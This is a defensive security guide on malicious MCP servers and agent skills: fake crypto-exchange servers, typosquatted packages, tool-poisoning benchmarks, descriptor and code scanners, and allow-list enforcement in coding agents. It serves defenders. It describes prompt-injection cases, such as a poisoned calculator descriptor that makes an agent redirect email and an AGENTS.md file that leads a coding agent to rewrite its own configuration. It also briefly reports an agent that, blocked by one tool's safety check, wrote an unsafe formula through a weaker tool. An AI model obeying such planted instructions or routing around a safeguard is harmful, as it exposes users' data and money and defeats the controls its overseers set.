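*Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a case that the security company Apiiro reported in November 2026. Two MCP servers posed as helpers for Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways, and offered to check a trader's points and eligibility. The attack did not require the agent to read a malicious instruction or call a tool.

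A user had to find one of the servers on GitHub, copy it and connect it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. The attackers manipulated GitHub's search to make this more likely. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the attackers' repositories, and 1,222 looked like fakes created in batches. A bot had made nearly all the code changes, which kept the projects looking active. Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might run, and one of the attackers' repositories came first in 18.

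The malicious code ran when the host started the server. In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server fetched its main payload after about 18 seconds, before the agent had called any tool, so asking the user to approve each tool call would not have stopped it. One part of the malware stole data. Another replaced cryptocurrency addresses the user copied with the attackers' own, so a victim who pasted an address without checking it would have paid the attackers.

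The attackers' 23 addresses had received about $49,900 since February, at mid-November prices. The Hacker News notes that this figure measures payments into the addresses, not victims' losses, and that Apiiro did not publish a number of victims. The whole sum also cannot be attributed to the MCP servers. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that only two of the operation's 36 active repositories were MCP servers, and that the others included trading bots and wallet tools.

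The Hacker News does not explain how Apiiro found the operation, but notes that scanners of package registries would have missed these servers because users ran them directly from a copied repository. GitHub had removed 17 of the 36 repositories by 26 November, the day Apiiro published its report.

### What else is in the registries

Other discoveries are similar. In early 2026, the security company Straiker described a copy of an MCP server for the Oura health-tracking ring. The copy installed a known data-stealing program. In June, OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, recorded an npm package whose name was chosen to attract people looking for an official MCP server for GitHub. The package's code ran during installation and sent out details of the user's computer.

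By 16 February 2026, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had classified 824 of them, nearly 8%, as malicious. Some of these posed as security scanners. Island, which sells a secure browser to businesses, confirmed roughly 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories while investigating a campaign that had begun to present malware as skills and MCP servers. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all brought up malicious repositories without being given a link. An agent that searches for its own tools could therefore find an attacker's repository even if the user never visits it.

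Neglected tools are a separate problem. OX Security surveyed 15,465 MCP servers listed in five public registries, and its research lead reported the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, October 2026). OX sells security products, and the contributed article promotes the company's full report and a webinar.

The 15,465 listed servers shared 5,095 hostnames, the names computers use to find a server on the network. OX found that 2.3% no longer resolved to any machine, or about 117 if that is a share of the hostnames. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for between $4 and $12 a year. A buyer would take over the server's established identity and receive requests from any agent still configured to use it. An allow-list that identified the server only by its hostname would continue to approve it.

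Six domains are a very small share of the total, and the article does not report that anyone had taken one over. The survey is evidence of an opportunity for attackers but does not measure how many servers are malicious. OX's other figures do not measure malice either. It found that 15.6% of hostnames led to machines outside the United States, which may break a company's rules about where its data can go. Another 0.45% used consumer tunnelling services, which let someone offer a server from a personal computer.

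OX also reported finding no review process in the marketplaces it studied. Even if they had one, a review of published code could not confirm what a remote server runs.

### Why the tests and the cases differ

MCPTox and most of MSB measure whether a model will act on misleading text. A perfect score would not have protected users of postmark-mcp, because the server's code copied their emails. The fake exchange servers only had to be started to do harm. The Paperclip skills did depend on an agent following instructions, but these were in a skill's setup guide, which neither benchmark covers. Their purpose was to run an ordinary credential-stealing program.

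Researchers and thieves choose methods for different reasons. Tool poisoning was a natural subject for research because it is specific to agents and, in 2025, nobody had measured it on a large scale. A thief can reuse existing malware, which works whichever model the victim uses and does not depend on the model following a malicious instruction.

The recorded cases may also underrepresent poisoned descriptions. Malicious code leaves files and network connections that security companies already know how to look for. But an agent that sends invoices to an outsider through approved tools, as in Microsoft's scenario, may leave only a log of permitted calls. Few thefts by tool poisoning have been documented. This could be because attackers seldom use it or because defenders seldom detect it, and the public record is not enough to tell which.

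The cases also don't show how likely a particular user is to encounter a malicious tool. Most of the reports come from companies that sell protection and benefit commercially from large numbers, and download and install counts don't measure how many people were harmed. The cases are more informative about how the attacks work. Anyone deciding whether to install a tool needs to check its code as well as its descriptor. Both postmark-mcp and the Paperclip skills were harmless when they first appeared, so approving an early version would not have protected users from the later ones.

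## Inspecting a tool before approving it

A reviewer can start with the check that takes the least effort, finding out who publishes the tool, and then read its full descriptor, scan that text, compare it with the code, and examine the code and its dependencies. The publisher check may expose an impostor before the reviewer has to read any code. Each check covers a different part of the tool, so passing one is weak evidence about the rest.

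### Who publishes the tool

A familiar name is weak evidence that a tool is genuine. The developer of the malicious postmark-mcp package used the name of Postmark's official server, and the fake Paperclip skills came from a GitHub organisation with almost the same name as the real one. It is safer to start at the website of the company whose service the tool connects to and follow its link to the tool. If the company does not link to the tool, someone else probably made it. That developer may be honest, but the company's reputation is not a reason to trust them.

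Popularity is poor evidence too. Fake accounts had starred the cryptocurrency servers that Apiiro investigated, and the Paperclip skills were trending on their registry on the day the attacker added malicious instructions to them.

The reviewer also needs to record which package and version the host will run, because the inspection applies only to that copy. A registry package can differ from the GitHub repository its page links to, so the reviewer should download and inspect the package itself. If a configuration doesn't name a version, as with the file reader's, the host may later run code that nobody inspected.

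### Reading the full descriptor

The reviewer should read the text the model will receive, since a registry's summary or a host's approval window may leave parts out. But a local server can only supply this text once it is running, and the fake cryptocurrency servers began their attack as soon as they started. The reviewer should start the server on an isolated machine, or read the descriptors in its source code. Since a server may offer different tools to callers with different credentials, the reviewer should request them using the same kind of account the agent will use.

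The full descriptor includes the description of every argument and any default values. For a skill, the reviewer has to read every file it refers to, because the malicious Paperclip instructions were in a separate setup guide. Warning signs include mentions of files or credentials that the job does not require, directions for using another tool, and requests to keep something from the user. Each argument should have a clear purpose. The file reader needs only a path, so if it also had an argument for the user's recent messages, the reviewer should find out why before approving it. Giving a tool an unnecessary argument was the most successful attack in MCP Security Bench.

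Many honest descriptors contain too little information to be much help. Shi and colleagues found that 2,170 of their 19,200 tools had no description, perhaps because some developers did not realise that the Python development kit takes descriptions from comments in the code. Of the 52 tools that Ye and colleagues studied, only 16 had complete and detailed descriptions, and seven lacked descriptions of their arguments. A vague description is therefore not a sign of malice, but it gives the reviewer nothing to check the tool against. The reviewer can ask the author to state what the tool reads, changes and sends elsewhere.

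### Scanning the descriptor

A person reading a descriptor cannot see characters that the screen does not display, and reading hundreds of descriptors takes a long time. Software can do some of this work. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification for a gateway that also checks calls, tool results and later changes to tools. It includes a scanner, which must examine every tool before an agent can use it. The scanner runs four checks in this order:

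1. It looks for hidden instructions, such as invisible characters, comments that a formatted page would not show, encoded text, long runs of blank space and phrases that try to give the model a new role.
2. It looks for injected commands in the description, including web addresses that could carry data out, words associated with gaining extra privileges and orders addressed to the model.
3. It examines the input schema for suspicious argument names, an excessive number of arguments and instructions inside the arguments' descriptions.
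4. It looks for attacks that involve other servers, such as references to those servers, directions to call outside tools and names that closely resemble those of known tools.

Each finding has a severity of "info", "warning" or "critical", and a server counts as safe only if the scanner finds nothing at all. If the scan itself fails, the specification requires the software to treat the tool as unsafe.

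A clean result means only that the scanner found nothing suspicious in the text. Microsoft's *Tutorial 07 — MCP Security Gateway* begins by scanning two tools, one that searches the web and one that executes arbitrary shell commands. The scanner passes both. Passing the second is reasonable because the shell access is openly described, but an agent with that tool could do almost anything the user's account allows. The reviewer has to judge separately whether the agent should have that access.

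The scanner depends on lists of text patterns. The built-in lists are only samples, and the software warns users to load their own rules before relying on it in production. Pattern matching works well for finding invisible characters and stock phrases, but it cannot determine whether a plausible sentence about a tool is true. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the filters it tested missed malicious descriptions that were plausible but false. Patterns can also flag honest text, since many legitimate descriptions instruct the model or mention other tools.

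It also matters who runs the scanner. Microsoft offers it as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, which was still in public preview when *Securing MCP a control plane for agent tool execution* introduced it. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a related package for developers who build MCP servers with its .NET software. The package scans a server's tools at start-up and, by default, prevents the server from starting if any look unsafe. This can protect an honest developer from a tampered tool, but a malicious developer would leave the package out, so users need a scan on their own side, in the host or a gateway.

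### Checking for lookalike names

To catch lookalike names, the specification says the scanner must flag any tool whose name is within a Levenshtein distance of 2 from the name of a tool already registered from another server. Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one name into another.

Microsoft's tutorial uses the names `read_file` and `raed_file`. Two replacements turn one into the other:

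```
read_file
raad_file    replace the first "e" with "a"
raed_file    replace the second "a" with "e"
```

The edit distance between the names is 2, and the scanner flags the second name. A single replacement cannot turn one name into the other because they differ in two places, and a single insertion or deletion cannot because they have the same length. A person skimming a list of tools could easily miss the difference.

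The same rule flags legitimate tools. A web search tool called `search` and a tool called `research` that compiles research reports are also at a distance of 2. The names `get` and `set` differ by one letter, and any two three-letter names that share a letter in the same position fall within the limit. In the tutorial, an exact match with a tool from another server is a critical finding, although two legitimate servers may both offer a tool called `search`. A match is a good reason to check who publishes each tool, but not to reject one automatically.

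The rule ignores names that differ by three or more edits, and it works only if the genuine tool is already registered. Someone who installed postmark-mcp without ever having used Postmark's official server would have had nothing to compare it with. In the tutorial, a near match is only a warning, and the scanner's command-line program signals failure only for critical findings. A company that runs the program automatically and checks only that signal would let a lookalike through.

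### Comparing the description with the code

If the source code is available, a reviewer can check whether the tool's description is true. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) tested a way to automate this. A language model first summarises what the code does, including its inputs, results and side effects, without relying on the author's description. It then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the summary matches the description. For example, a description containing an instruction to read a private key would not match code that only adds two numbers.

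The researchers used 503 tools, of which 377 had malicious instructions in their descriptions and 126 were unaltered. The code was harmless in every case. The best of five models, Qwen3-14B, classified 93.8% of the tools correctly. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful cases it missed, was 3.5%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flagged, was 12.7%. (The paper's count of individual errors, 16 missed attacks and 15 false alarms, gives slightly different rates of 4.2% and 11.9%.)

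Song and colleagues compared this with methods that read only the description. The existing detectors PromptArmor and DataSentinel look for injected instructions, and a perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

| Method | Material it reads | Poisoned tools missed | Harmless tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with Qwen3-14B | Description and code | 3.5% | 12.7% |
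| Asking a model whether the text contains an attack | Description | 0% | 91.3% |
| PromptArmor | Description | 60.7% | 1.6% |
| DataSentinel (large version) | Description | 75.1% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Description | 100% | 0% |

The methods that read only the description either missed most of the attacks or flagged nearly every tool, which supports using the code. But the test was fairly easy in one respect, because the researchers inserted attack text from existing collections into ordinary descriptions and did not test attackers who write misleading code to fool the comparison. Also, three quarters of the tools were poisoned, so labelling every tool malicious would have been right 75% of the time.

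Poisoned tools are presumably much rarer in a real registry, which makes false alarms more of a problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tools are poisoned. At the paper's error rates, the comparison would catch nine or ten of them and flag about 126 harmless tools. A reviewer would have to read roughly 14 flagged tools to find each poisoned one, though that is still far less work than reading all 1,000.

Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model. Qwen3-8B missed 7.4% of the attacks and flagged 9.5% of the harmless tools. Phi-4 missed about as few attacks as Qwen3-14B but flagged 31% of the harmless tools. Vicuna-7B, a much older model, missed 98.1% of the attacks and was right about only 23.1% of the tools overall, partly because some tools were too long for it to process. Song and colleagues do not give a cost per tool, but the method needs only two prompts and works with models small enough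 to run locally. In two cases, the malicious text kept the checking model from giving a usable answer, which a reviewer should treat as a failed check.

Nearly all of Qwen3-14B's false alarms involved descriptions that overstated what the code did. The study counted these as errors because nobody had poisoned the tools, but Shi and colleagues would count them as genuine mismatches, the kind they found most often in real tools. A mismatch shows that the description is unreliable, but the reviewer still has to find out why.

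Shi and colleagues also found that the wording of the question affects the answer. When they asked a model whether a tool's description and its code were consistent, it found only 47% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample of 400 tools. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. Their checker uses both questions, and a third prompt to settle disagreements, which occurred for 38% of the sample. It found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

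The 97% figure is probably too high for the full collection. The sample contained equal numbers of tools that the checker had flagged and passed, but in the full collection it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools in the sample had mismatches. At that rate, the checker would have missed nearly 400 mismatched tools in the full collection and found about 83% of all the mismatched tools there. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors.

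Some of the mismatches would matter a great deal to a user. According to its description, one tool for a financial exchange would ask the user to confirm each order, but its code submitted orders immediately. Another tool's description implied that it converted PDF files on the user's machine, but its code uploaded them to an outside service. A text scanner may find nothing suspicious in either description. Snyk's Agent Scan, a security scanner for agents, flagged only 50 of the 197 confirmed mismatches in the sample, and the general code scanner Semgrep flagged five, though neither was designed to find such mismatches.

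About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, so a reviewer who finds one should check the server's other tools. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries require evidence of consistency before publication and show the results to users, which would save each user from repeating the work.

### Writing a new description from the code

In April 2026, Ye and colleagues published TrustDesc, a system that replaces the tool author's description with a new one generated from the tool's code. The model receives only the new description, so no detector has to recognise hidden instructions or promotional claims in the original.

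TrustDesc first finds the function that runs when a model calls the tool, then follows that function's calls to collect the code behind the tool. A model then removes any code the tool can never use. For example, the code behind one chart-making tool could change a chart's style, but the tool never used that option. When the unused code was left in, even an advanced model wrongly wrote that the tool offered custom styles.

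Before writing the description, TrustDesc deletes comments from the code, shortens long names and removes promotional words from the names that remain. An attacker could otherwise use any of these to influence the model that writes the description.

The last stage tests the new description. An agent attempts tasks based on each testable claim, a model judges the results, and TrustDesc removes claims that prove false. One draft said that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign at the start of a formula. The test produced an error, so TrustDesc corrected the description to say that the user must include the sign. This stage runs the tool's code, so a reviewer who does not yet trust the tool should do this testing on an isolated machine.

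Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. The gain is only seven or eight tasks, and it may be slightly inflated because the researchers based half of the tasks on the new descriptions. More importantly, replacing the descriptions did not make the tools less useful.

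The process is cheap, averaging $0.013 and 25.7 seconds per tool with Gemini 3 Flash, $0.106 and 52 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and $0.067 and 97 seconds with GPT-5.2. A user pays this once per tool, unless the code changes and the tool needs a new description. The new descriptions raised the cost of running tasks by only 0.3% on average.

The researchers also collected seven publicly known poisoned descriptions, five with malicious instructions and two with promotional claims. None of the harmful text appeared in the versions TrustDesc wrote. The sample is small, but the result follows from the design, since TrustDesc does not use the original description.

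An attacker could still try to influence the new description through names in the code. In a test, a model tried this over 15 rounds, with each altered tool competing against an otherwise identical one. Agents chose the altered tools between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect, and the model did not improve over the rounds.

The new descriptions also included safety limits that tool authors had left out. The spreadsheet tool's code blocked certain unsafe formulas, but its original description omitted this. An agent that tried to write such a formula got an error and then used a tool with weaker checks to write it anyway. With the limit in the new description, the model could refuse the task before calling either tool.

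TrustDesc cannot make a malicious tool safe. Ye and colleagues assume that the tool's code is not overtly malicious. They argue that existing antivirus and code-scanning tools can catch harmful code before installation, but tests of those scanners suggest this is too optimistic.

### Examining the code and its dependencies

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 7,027 tools with harmful code and 1,147 repositories of real tools presumed harmless. One of the detectors was VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus scanners. It raised no false alarms but missed at least 98% of samples for every kind of harmful behaviour.

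Antivirus scanners mainly recognise malicious code that is already known, and these samples were new. A clean VirusTotal result is therefore weak evidence that a new tool is safe. The scan is still worth running, because some thieves reuse old malware, as in the fake Oura server.

The researchers also combined the six detectors, flagging a tool if any one of them did. This was right 81.4% of the time, the highest accuracy in the test. However, the harmful tools outnumbered the harmless repositories by about six to one, so flagging everything would have been right about 86% of the time. The combination flagged about two thirds of the harmless repositories, ranging from 51% to 82% by category, so a company that rejected every flagged tool would lose most of the harmless ones. Two of the researchers examined 200 of the flagged tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

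A single detector can still be useful for finding particular kinds of harmful tool. In the larger of the two test sets, Cisco's MCP Scanner caught between 80% and 91% of the tools that stole data, and it wrongly flagged no more than 2% of the harmless repositories in any category. However, it missed nearly all of several other kinds of harmful tool. An alarm from this scanner therefore deserves attention, but a scan that raises no alarm is not enough reason to approve a tool.

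False alarms are common partly because useful tools do things that malware also does. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a scanner that often treated ordinary access to files or programs as evidence of an attack. The paper is mainly about accidental flaws, such as code that passes a tool's argument to a dangerous operation without checking it. An attacker can exploit such a flaw in a legitimate tool, and the tool's description would not reveal it. VIPER-MCP traces how data moves through the code, then runs the tool to confirm the problem. It raised no false alarms on its set of harmless servers, but it missed types of flaw it does not cover, such as those involving database commands.

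No scanner is reliable enough, so a person should read the code of any tool that will handle sensitive data. This is often practical, because 88% of the 10,573 real tools that Hu and colleagues collected had fewer than 100 lines of code. The reviewer should find out which files the tool opens, which addresses it contacts, which commands it runs and what happens during installation and start-up, and check that the tool's purpose explains each of these. The reviewer has to read every line, since a single line of code carried out the theft in postmark-mcp.

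The packages a tool depends on are usually far too large to read in this way, but the reviewer can at least look them up in a database of known problems. Microsoft's gateway specification includes this check, which sends each package's name and version to OSV, the public database that recorded the fake GitHub server in June. The check covers only packages that someone has registered for it, so the list of registered packages needs to include the dependencies' own dependencies.

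If the software cannot reach OSV, the specification requires it to return an empty list, which is a design flaw because a package with no known problems gives the same result. Microsoft calls this failing closed, but elsewhere in the specification that term means refusing whenever something goes wrong. The software must log the error, but a program that reads only the list would treat the package as clean. A reviewer should treat a failed lookup as an unfinished check and repeat it. Even a successful lookup can find only problems already reported.

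### When the code is out of reach

A reviewer may have no code to inspect if the server is remote. The methods of Song and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues both need the source code. Ye and colleagues randomly chose 20 servers but had to drop eight that were remote or required a paid account.

Even if the operator publishes source code, the reviewer cannot confirm that the server runs it. The reviewer can still establish who the operator is, read and scan the descriptor, and try the tool with harmless data. But a correct answer does not show whether the server kept a copy of the data or passed it on.

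If the source code is public and its licence allows it, an organisation can avoid this problem by inspecting the code and running its own copy. Otherwise, the reviewer has to decide whether to trust the operator with everything the agent will send.

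## Writing and enforcing an allow-list

After approving a tool, an organisation has to decide how narrowly to describe it in the allow-list. An entry can name a publisher, a server, a tool, a version or the arguments a tool may receive. Broad entries take less work to maintain, but they permit more that nobody has reviewed.

### Choosing what to list

Listing a publisher takes the least work because it covers everything that publisher offers now or later. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, administrators of its coding agent, Copilot, can similarly restrict the installation of plugins (add-on packages) to listed marketplaces, each identified by something like a code repository or hostname. A list of publishers keeps out tools from unlisted publishers, and would have excluded the fake postmark-mcp package if the entry identified Postmark's own account and not just the product's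 name. But it also admits every bad release from a listed publisher, including one uploaded by someone who has stolen the publisher's credentials.

When an allow-list names servers, the host can start or contact only those servers. A local server has to be checked before it starts, because it can attack on start-up, as the fake cryptocurrency servers did. A check on tool calls would have come too late to stop them. An organisation can keep a list of servers up to date fairly easily, since an entry needs changing only when a server's address or start-up command changes. However, Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* warns that an entry allows every tool on the server, including any that the server silently adds later.

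Listing individual tools solves that problem, because a new tool stays blocked until someone approves it. An organisation can also accept a server's search tool and refuse its delete tool. But an approved tool can change its behaviour and keep its name. A blocked tool can also do harm if the host still shows its descriptor to the model. In Invariant Labs' experiment, the calculator's descriptor led the agent to redirect an email without calling the calculator. The host should therefore refuse calls to unlisted tools and keep those tools out of the model's context. The list also becomes much longer. The servers that Shi and colleagues examined had nearly nine tools each on average, so approving every tool on 50 such servers would take more than 400 entries.

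An entry that fixes the version stops new code from arriving without review, but the organisation then has to review every update it wants, including urgent security fixes. Fixing the version does not help if the approved version is already malicious, or if a remote operator changes the code behind the same address. Administrators can also easily leave the version open by accident. One entry in GitHub's example allow-list gives the exact command that starts a browser-automation server, but the command specifies the latest release, so Copilot would accept it whatever code that release contained.

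Rules about arguments are the most precise. They could limit an email tool to company addresses, or a file reader to one folder. In GitHub's example, Copilot is not allowed to read the folder that usually holds a user's login keys, and has to ask before it publishes code. The rules GitHub documents cover shell commands, file access and network addresses, so limiting the arguments of an MCP tool requires a gateway or a check in the server. Even a good rule lets through harmful content in a permitted argument, such as confidential text in an email to an approved address. Someone also has to write and test the rules for each tool, and a rule that is too strict blocks legitimate work.

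Few organisations could maintain all five levels for every tool. A reasonable compromise is to list servers everywhere, list individual tools on servers that handle sensitive data, and write argument rules only for tools that send, delete or pay for something.

Each entry also needs upkeep. *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends recording each tool's approved version, required permissions, data sensitivity, security review date and approval expiry date. It also recommends automatically removing tools whose approval has expired, so that forgotten approvals don't last indefinitely. However, if a review runs late, people lose a tool they depend on.

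### The order of checks in a gateway

The draft gateway specification from Microsoft requires a gateway to check every call in this order before forwarding it:

1. If the tool is on the deny-list, the gateway refuses the call.
2. If the allow-list has any entries and the tool is not among them, the gateway refuses the call.
3. If the tool is on a list of sensitive tools, the gateway asks for approval. It refuses the call if the answer is no, if the answer is still pending, or if nobody has set up a way to ask.
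4. If the agent has used up its permitted number of calls, the gateway refuses the call.
5. Otherwise, the gateway allows the call.

The gateway records every decision, whatever the outcome. Suppose an office agent has the following policy, and its organisation has set up a window in which the user approves sensitive calls:

```json
{
  "allowed_tools": ["read_file", "send_email"],
  "denied_tools": ["delete_file"],
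  "sensitive_tools": ["send_email"],
  "rate_limit": 20
}
```

The agent first calls `read_file` to open some meeting notes. The tool is not on the deny-list, it is on the allow-list, and it is not sensitive. The agent has 20 calls left, so the gateway deducts one and allows the call.

Next, the agent calls `send_email` to send a summary to a colleague. This call also passes the first two checks, but the tool is sensitive, so the gateway shows the user the request. If the user approves, the gateway deducts another call and forwards the message. If the user hasn't responded, the request is still pending and the gateway blocks it.

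The third call is to `export_notes`, a tool that the file server added last week. It is not on the deny-list, because nobody knew it existed. It is not on the allow-list either, so the gateway refuses the call at the second step without asking the user.

The allow-list already excludes `delete_file`, and the deny-list protects against a later mistake. If someone adds `delete_file` to the allow-list without checking the rest of the policy, the gateway will still refuse it.

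Because approval comes before the rate limit, the limit does not cap the number of requests sent to the person approving calls, and the gateway may refuse a call that they have just approved. The specification is also inconsistent. A separate clause requires every intercepted call to use up one unit of the agent's budget, but a call refused at an earlier step never reaches the rate limit. Developers will have to choose whether to count these refused calls. Counting them seems safer, because it would also restrain an agent that keeps retrying them.

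### Empty lists and ambiguous names

In Microsoft's specification, the allow-list is empty by default, and an empty list permits every tool because the second check, against the allow-list, applies only if the list has at least one entry. An administrator who removes the last approved tool, expecting to shut off all access, would instead allow every tool not on the deny-list. This is hard to reconcile with the specification's principle that unknown agents get no tool access until someone grants it.

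Other products treat an empty list in the opposite way. In Claude Code, Copilot and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, an empty allow-list blocks all servers, except some built-in or organisation-supplied ones in Claude Code and Copilot. Leaving out the list permits all servers. An administrator who moves a policy from one product to another could easily get this wrong. The simplest safeguard is to test the policy with an unapproved tool and confirm that the software blocks it.

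A second problem is that tools on different servers can share a name. The specification's check on a call receives the agent's identifier, the tool's name and the arguments, but nothing that identifies the server. If an approved server and an unapproved one both offer `read_file`, a single entry permits both tools. The specification recommends, but does not require, a configuration record that pairs each server's settings with its own lists. With a separate policy for each server, approval of `read_file` applies only to the server that the reviewer inspected.

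The organisation then has to identify the server by something its users do not choose. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* warns administrators of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that a server's name is only a label the user assigns. A user could call any server `github`. An allow-list entry should instead identify a remote server by its web address, or a local one by the exact command that starts it.

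Mixing the two kinds of entry can leave a gap. Once an allow-list contains a web address, Claude Code stops matching remote servers by name, and once it contains a command, Claude Code stops matching local servers by name. But a list with a command and the name `github`, but no address, still admits any remote server with that name. An administrator who wants firm control over both types of server needs to list at least one address and one command, and should leave names out.

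Codex requires both a server's name and its address or command to match the allow-list. A developer's note in *Agent IDE*, a project based on Codex's code, explains that this prevents a user from getting around the list by renaming a server. The note also acknowledges that checking the path to a local program does not detect whether someone has replaced the program stored there. Checking a fingerprint of the program would detect that, but the developer was concerned that it would break updates.

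Exact matching is much safer on an allow-list than on a deny-list. Claude Code compares every argument in a local server's command, in order, so even a small difference prevents a match. Claude Code then blocks the server if it is using an allow-list, but a deny-list entry has no effect. A deny-list can also miss addresses. Anthropic notes that an entry with a full hostname and no port number blocks only the standard port. A deny-list is useful for making exceptions to an allow-list, but is a poor substitute for one.

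### Where products enforce the list

A host can refuse to start a server on the user's machine. A gateway can apply one policy to many agents, but only to calls that pass through it. A cloud provider can refuse requests to its own services whichever agent sends them, but it cannot control a tool running on someone's laptop.

| Control | What the administrator lists | Where the check happens | Can a user override it? |
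|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's gateway specification | Tools, by name | Gateway | Only by reaching the tool without the gateway |
| Amazon's AgentCore Gateway, with policies | The tools each agent may call | Gateway | Only by reaching the tool without the gateway |
| Google Cloud's access policies | Use of MCP, and of tools that can make changes | Google Cloud | Only with permission to change the policies |
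| Gemini CLI's tool list | Tools | Host | Yes, because the list is in the user's own settings |
| Claude Code | Servers, by address, command or name | Host | Not if the administrator makes the managed list exclusive |
| GitHub Copilot | Servers, by address, command or name | Host | No, though teams can replace a list marked as overridable |
| Codex | Servers, by name together with address or command | Host | No, though a list delivered from the cloud may fail to load |

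By default, anyone using Claude Code can connect any server. The strictest alternative is a `managed-mcp.json` file, which gives every user the same servers and prevents them from adding others. An administrator can instead publish an allow-list for users to choose from, but must also turn on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. Otherwise, Claude Code merges the administrator's allow-list with each user's own, so users can allow other servers. Claude Code always merges deny-lists, and nothing overrides them, so users can make the policy stricter for themselves. Neither option covers every server. The allow-list doesn't apply to some built-in servers, and administrators control the connectors supplied by Anthropic's desktop app through separate organisation settings.

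GitHub released its current controls for general use on 6 August 2026 (*MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, 2026). At release, the Copilot app, the command-line version and Visual Studio Code enforced them. The settings have the same names as Claude Code's but combine differently. If several sources define an allow-list, Copilot runs a server only if all of them permit it, so an extra list can never widen access. However, deny-lists cannot block GitHub's own built-in servers, and when Copilot works in the cloud, the lists do not cover servers defined in a repository's custom agent profiles. GitHub advises organisations to restrict those with a firewall.

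GitHub also has an older method, in which an organisation runs its own registry and Copilot is meant to accept only the servers listed there. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* recommends against relying on this method, because it matches only names or identifiers and users can bypass it. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* adds that it cannot yet strictly prevent unlisted servers from being installed. An organisation that uses this method may have much weaker protection than it thinks.

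Codex users cannot override an administrator's list, but the list does not always reach them. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as it stood in June 2026, Codex can fetch requirements from OpenAI's service when a user signs in. If the fetch fails and there is no valid saved copy, Codex continues without them. Administrators can avoid relying on the network by installing the requirements in a system folder on each machine. Copilot has a setting for the same problem that requires a fresh download at start-up and restricts the agent until the download succeeds, so users need a working connection to start.

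AWS's main control for deployed agents, AgentCore Gateway, is unsafe by default because any agent that can reach the gateway can immediately use a newly added tool. To turn the gateway into an allow-list, an administrator has to add policies that refuse every call they do not explicitly permit. For developers' machines, AWS describes a separate list of approved servers, which the host downloads at start-up. The host blocks unlisted servers and shuts down any that an administrator has removed from the list.

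Google Cloud describes two controls, the first much stronger than the second. For Google's own cloud services, administrators can restrict the use of MCP across an organisation, a folder or a single project, and can deny agents access to tools that change important resources. For Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, Google suggests listing the permitted tools in a settings file in the user's home folder. This can prevent accidents, but the user or any program running under the user's account can edit the file.

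Microsoft (2026) describes combining several of these layers inside the company. It keeps a list of vetted servers, each with an owner and an approval record. The software that runs the agents also checks each tool against an allow-list, so a model cannot call an unapproved tool. Employees who connect to an unapproved server get a reminder and instructions for registering it. Microsoft says this corrects people quickly and improves its inventory, though a reminder is weaker than a block.

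If a new allow-list blocks a server that someone already uses, Claude Code removes the server from that person's list without warning, so Anthropic advises administrators to tell users beforehand. Claude Code can also log which servers and tools people use. Administrators could collect these logs for a few weeks to decide what to review first.

### Protecting the list from the agent

A coding agent usually runs under the user's account and can edit the user's files, which may include its own settings. If the allow-list is in one of those files, anyone who can mislead the agent may be able to change the list.

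In *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported an attack on a coding agent's settings. The company's software had stopped a customer's agent from installing a known malicious package, and its researchers traced the attempt to an `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's downloads folder. Many coding agents read and follow the instructions in this kind of text file when they start work in a folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it led the agent to rewrite its own configuration, which could then allow an attacker to run malware or take over the user's account with the agent's provider.

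Nobody knew how the file had got there. The researchers say a website can save a file to the downloads folder without the user's approval, and they reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. They argue that the makers of these agents have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows such a file is working as designed. Forever Security sells protection against attacks like this, and its report describes a single customer, but the tests on two products suggest that the weakness is not limited to one of them. About half of the company's customers had someone who ran agents in their downloads folder. Users can reduce the risk by running agents elsewhere.

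Registering an MCP server is a configuration change, so an agent that can edit its configuration can register a server that nobody has approved. The host will refuse to load that server if it reads its allow-list from somewhere the agent cannot write, but if the list is in the same configuration file, the agent can approve the server in the same edit.

For this reason, Claude Code looks for its managed server file in system folders that ordinary users cannot change. An agent running with administrator privileges can write to those folders, so the protection is lost. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* likewise tells administrators of Visual Studio Code to deliver Copilot's lists through managed settings rather than a developer's editor settings. GitHub's method stores the list as a file in one of the organisation's repositories. Anyone who can commit to that repository's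 main branch can change the policy for the whole organisation, so a coding agent's account should not have that permission.

Storing the list safely does not help if the agent can act without using a listed tool. In Forever Security's case, the agent was installing a package, which a list of MCP servers does not control. An agent that can run shell commands also needs rules for those commands. Codex, for example, lets administrators forbid particular commands or require approval for them, and applies the strictest rule that matches.

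### What an allow-list cannot judge

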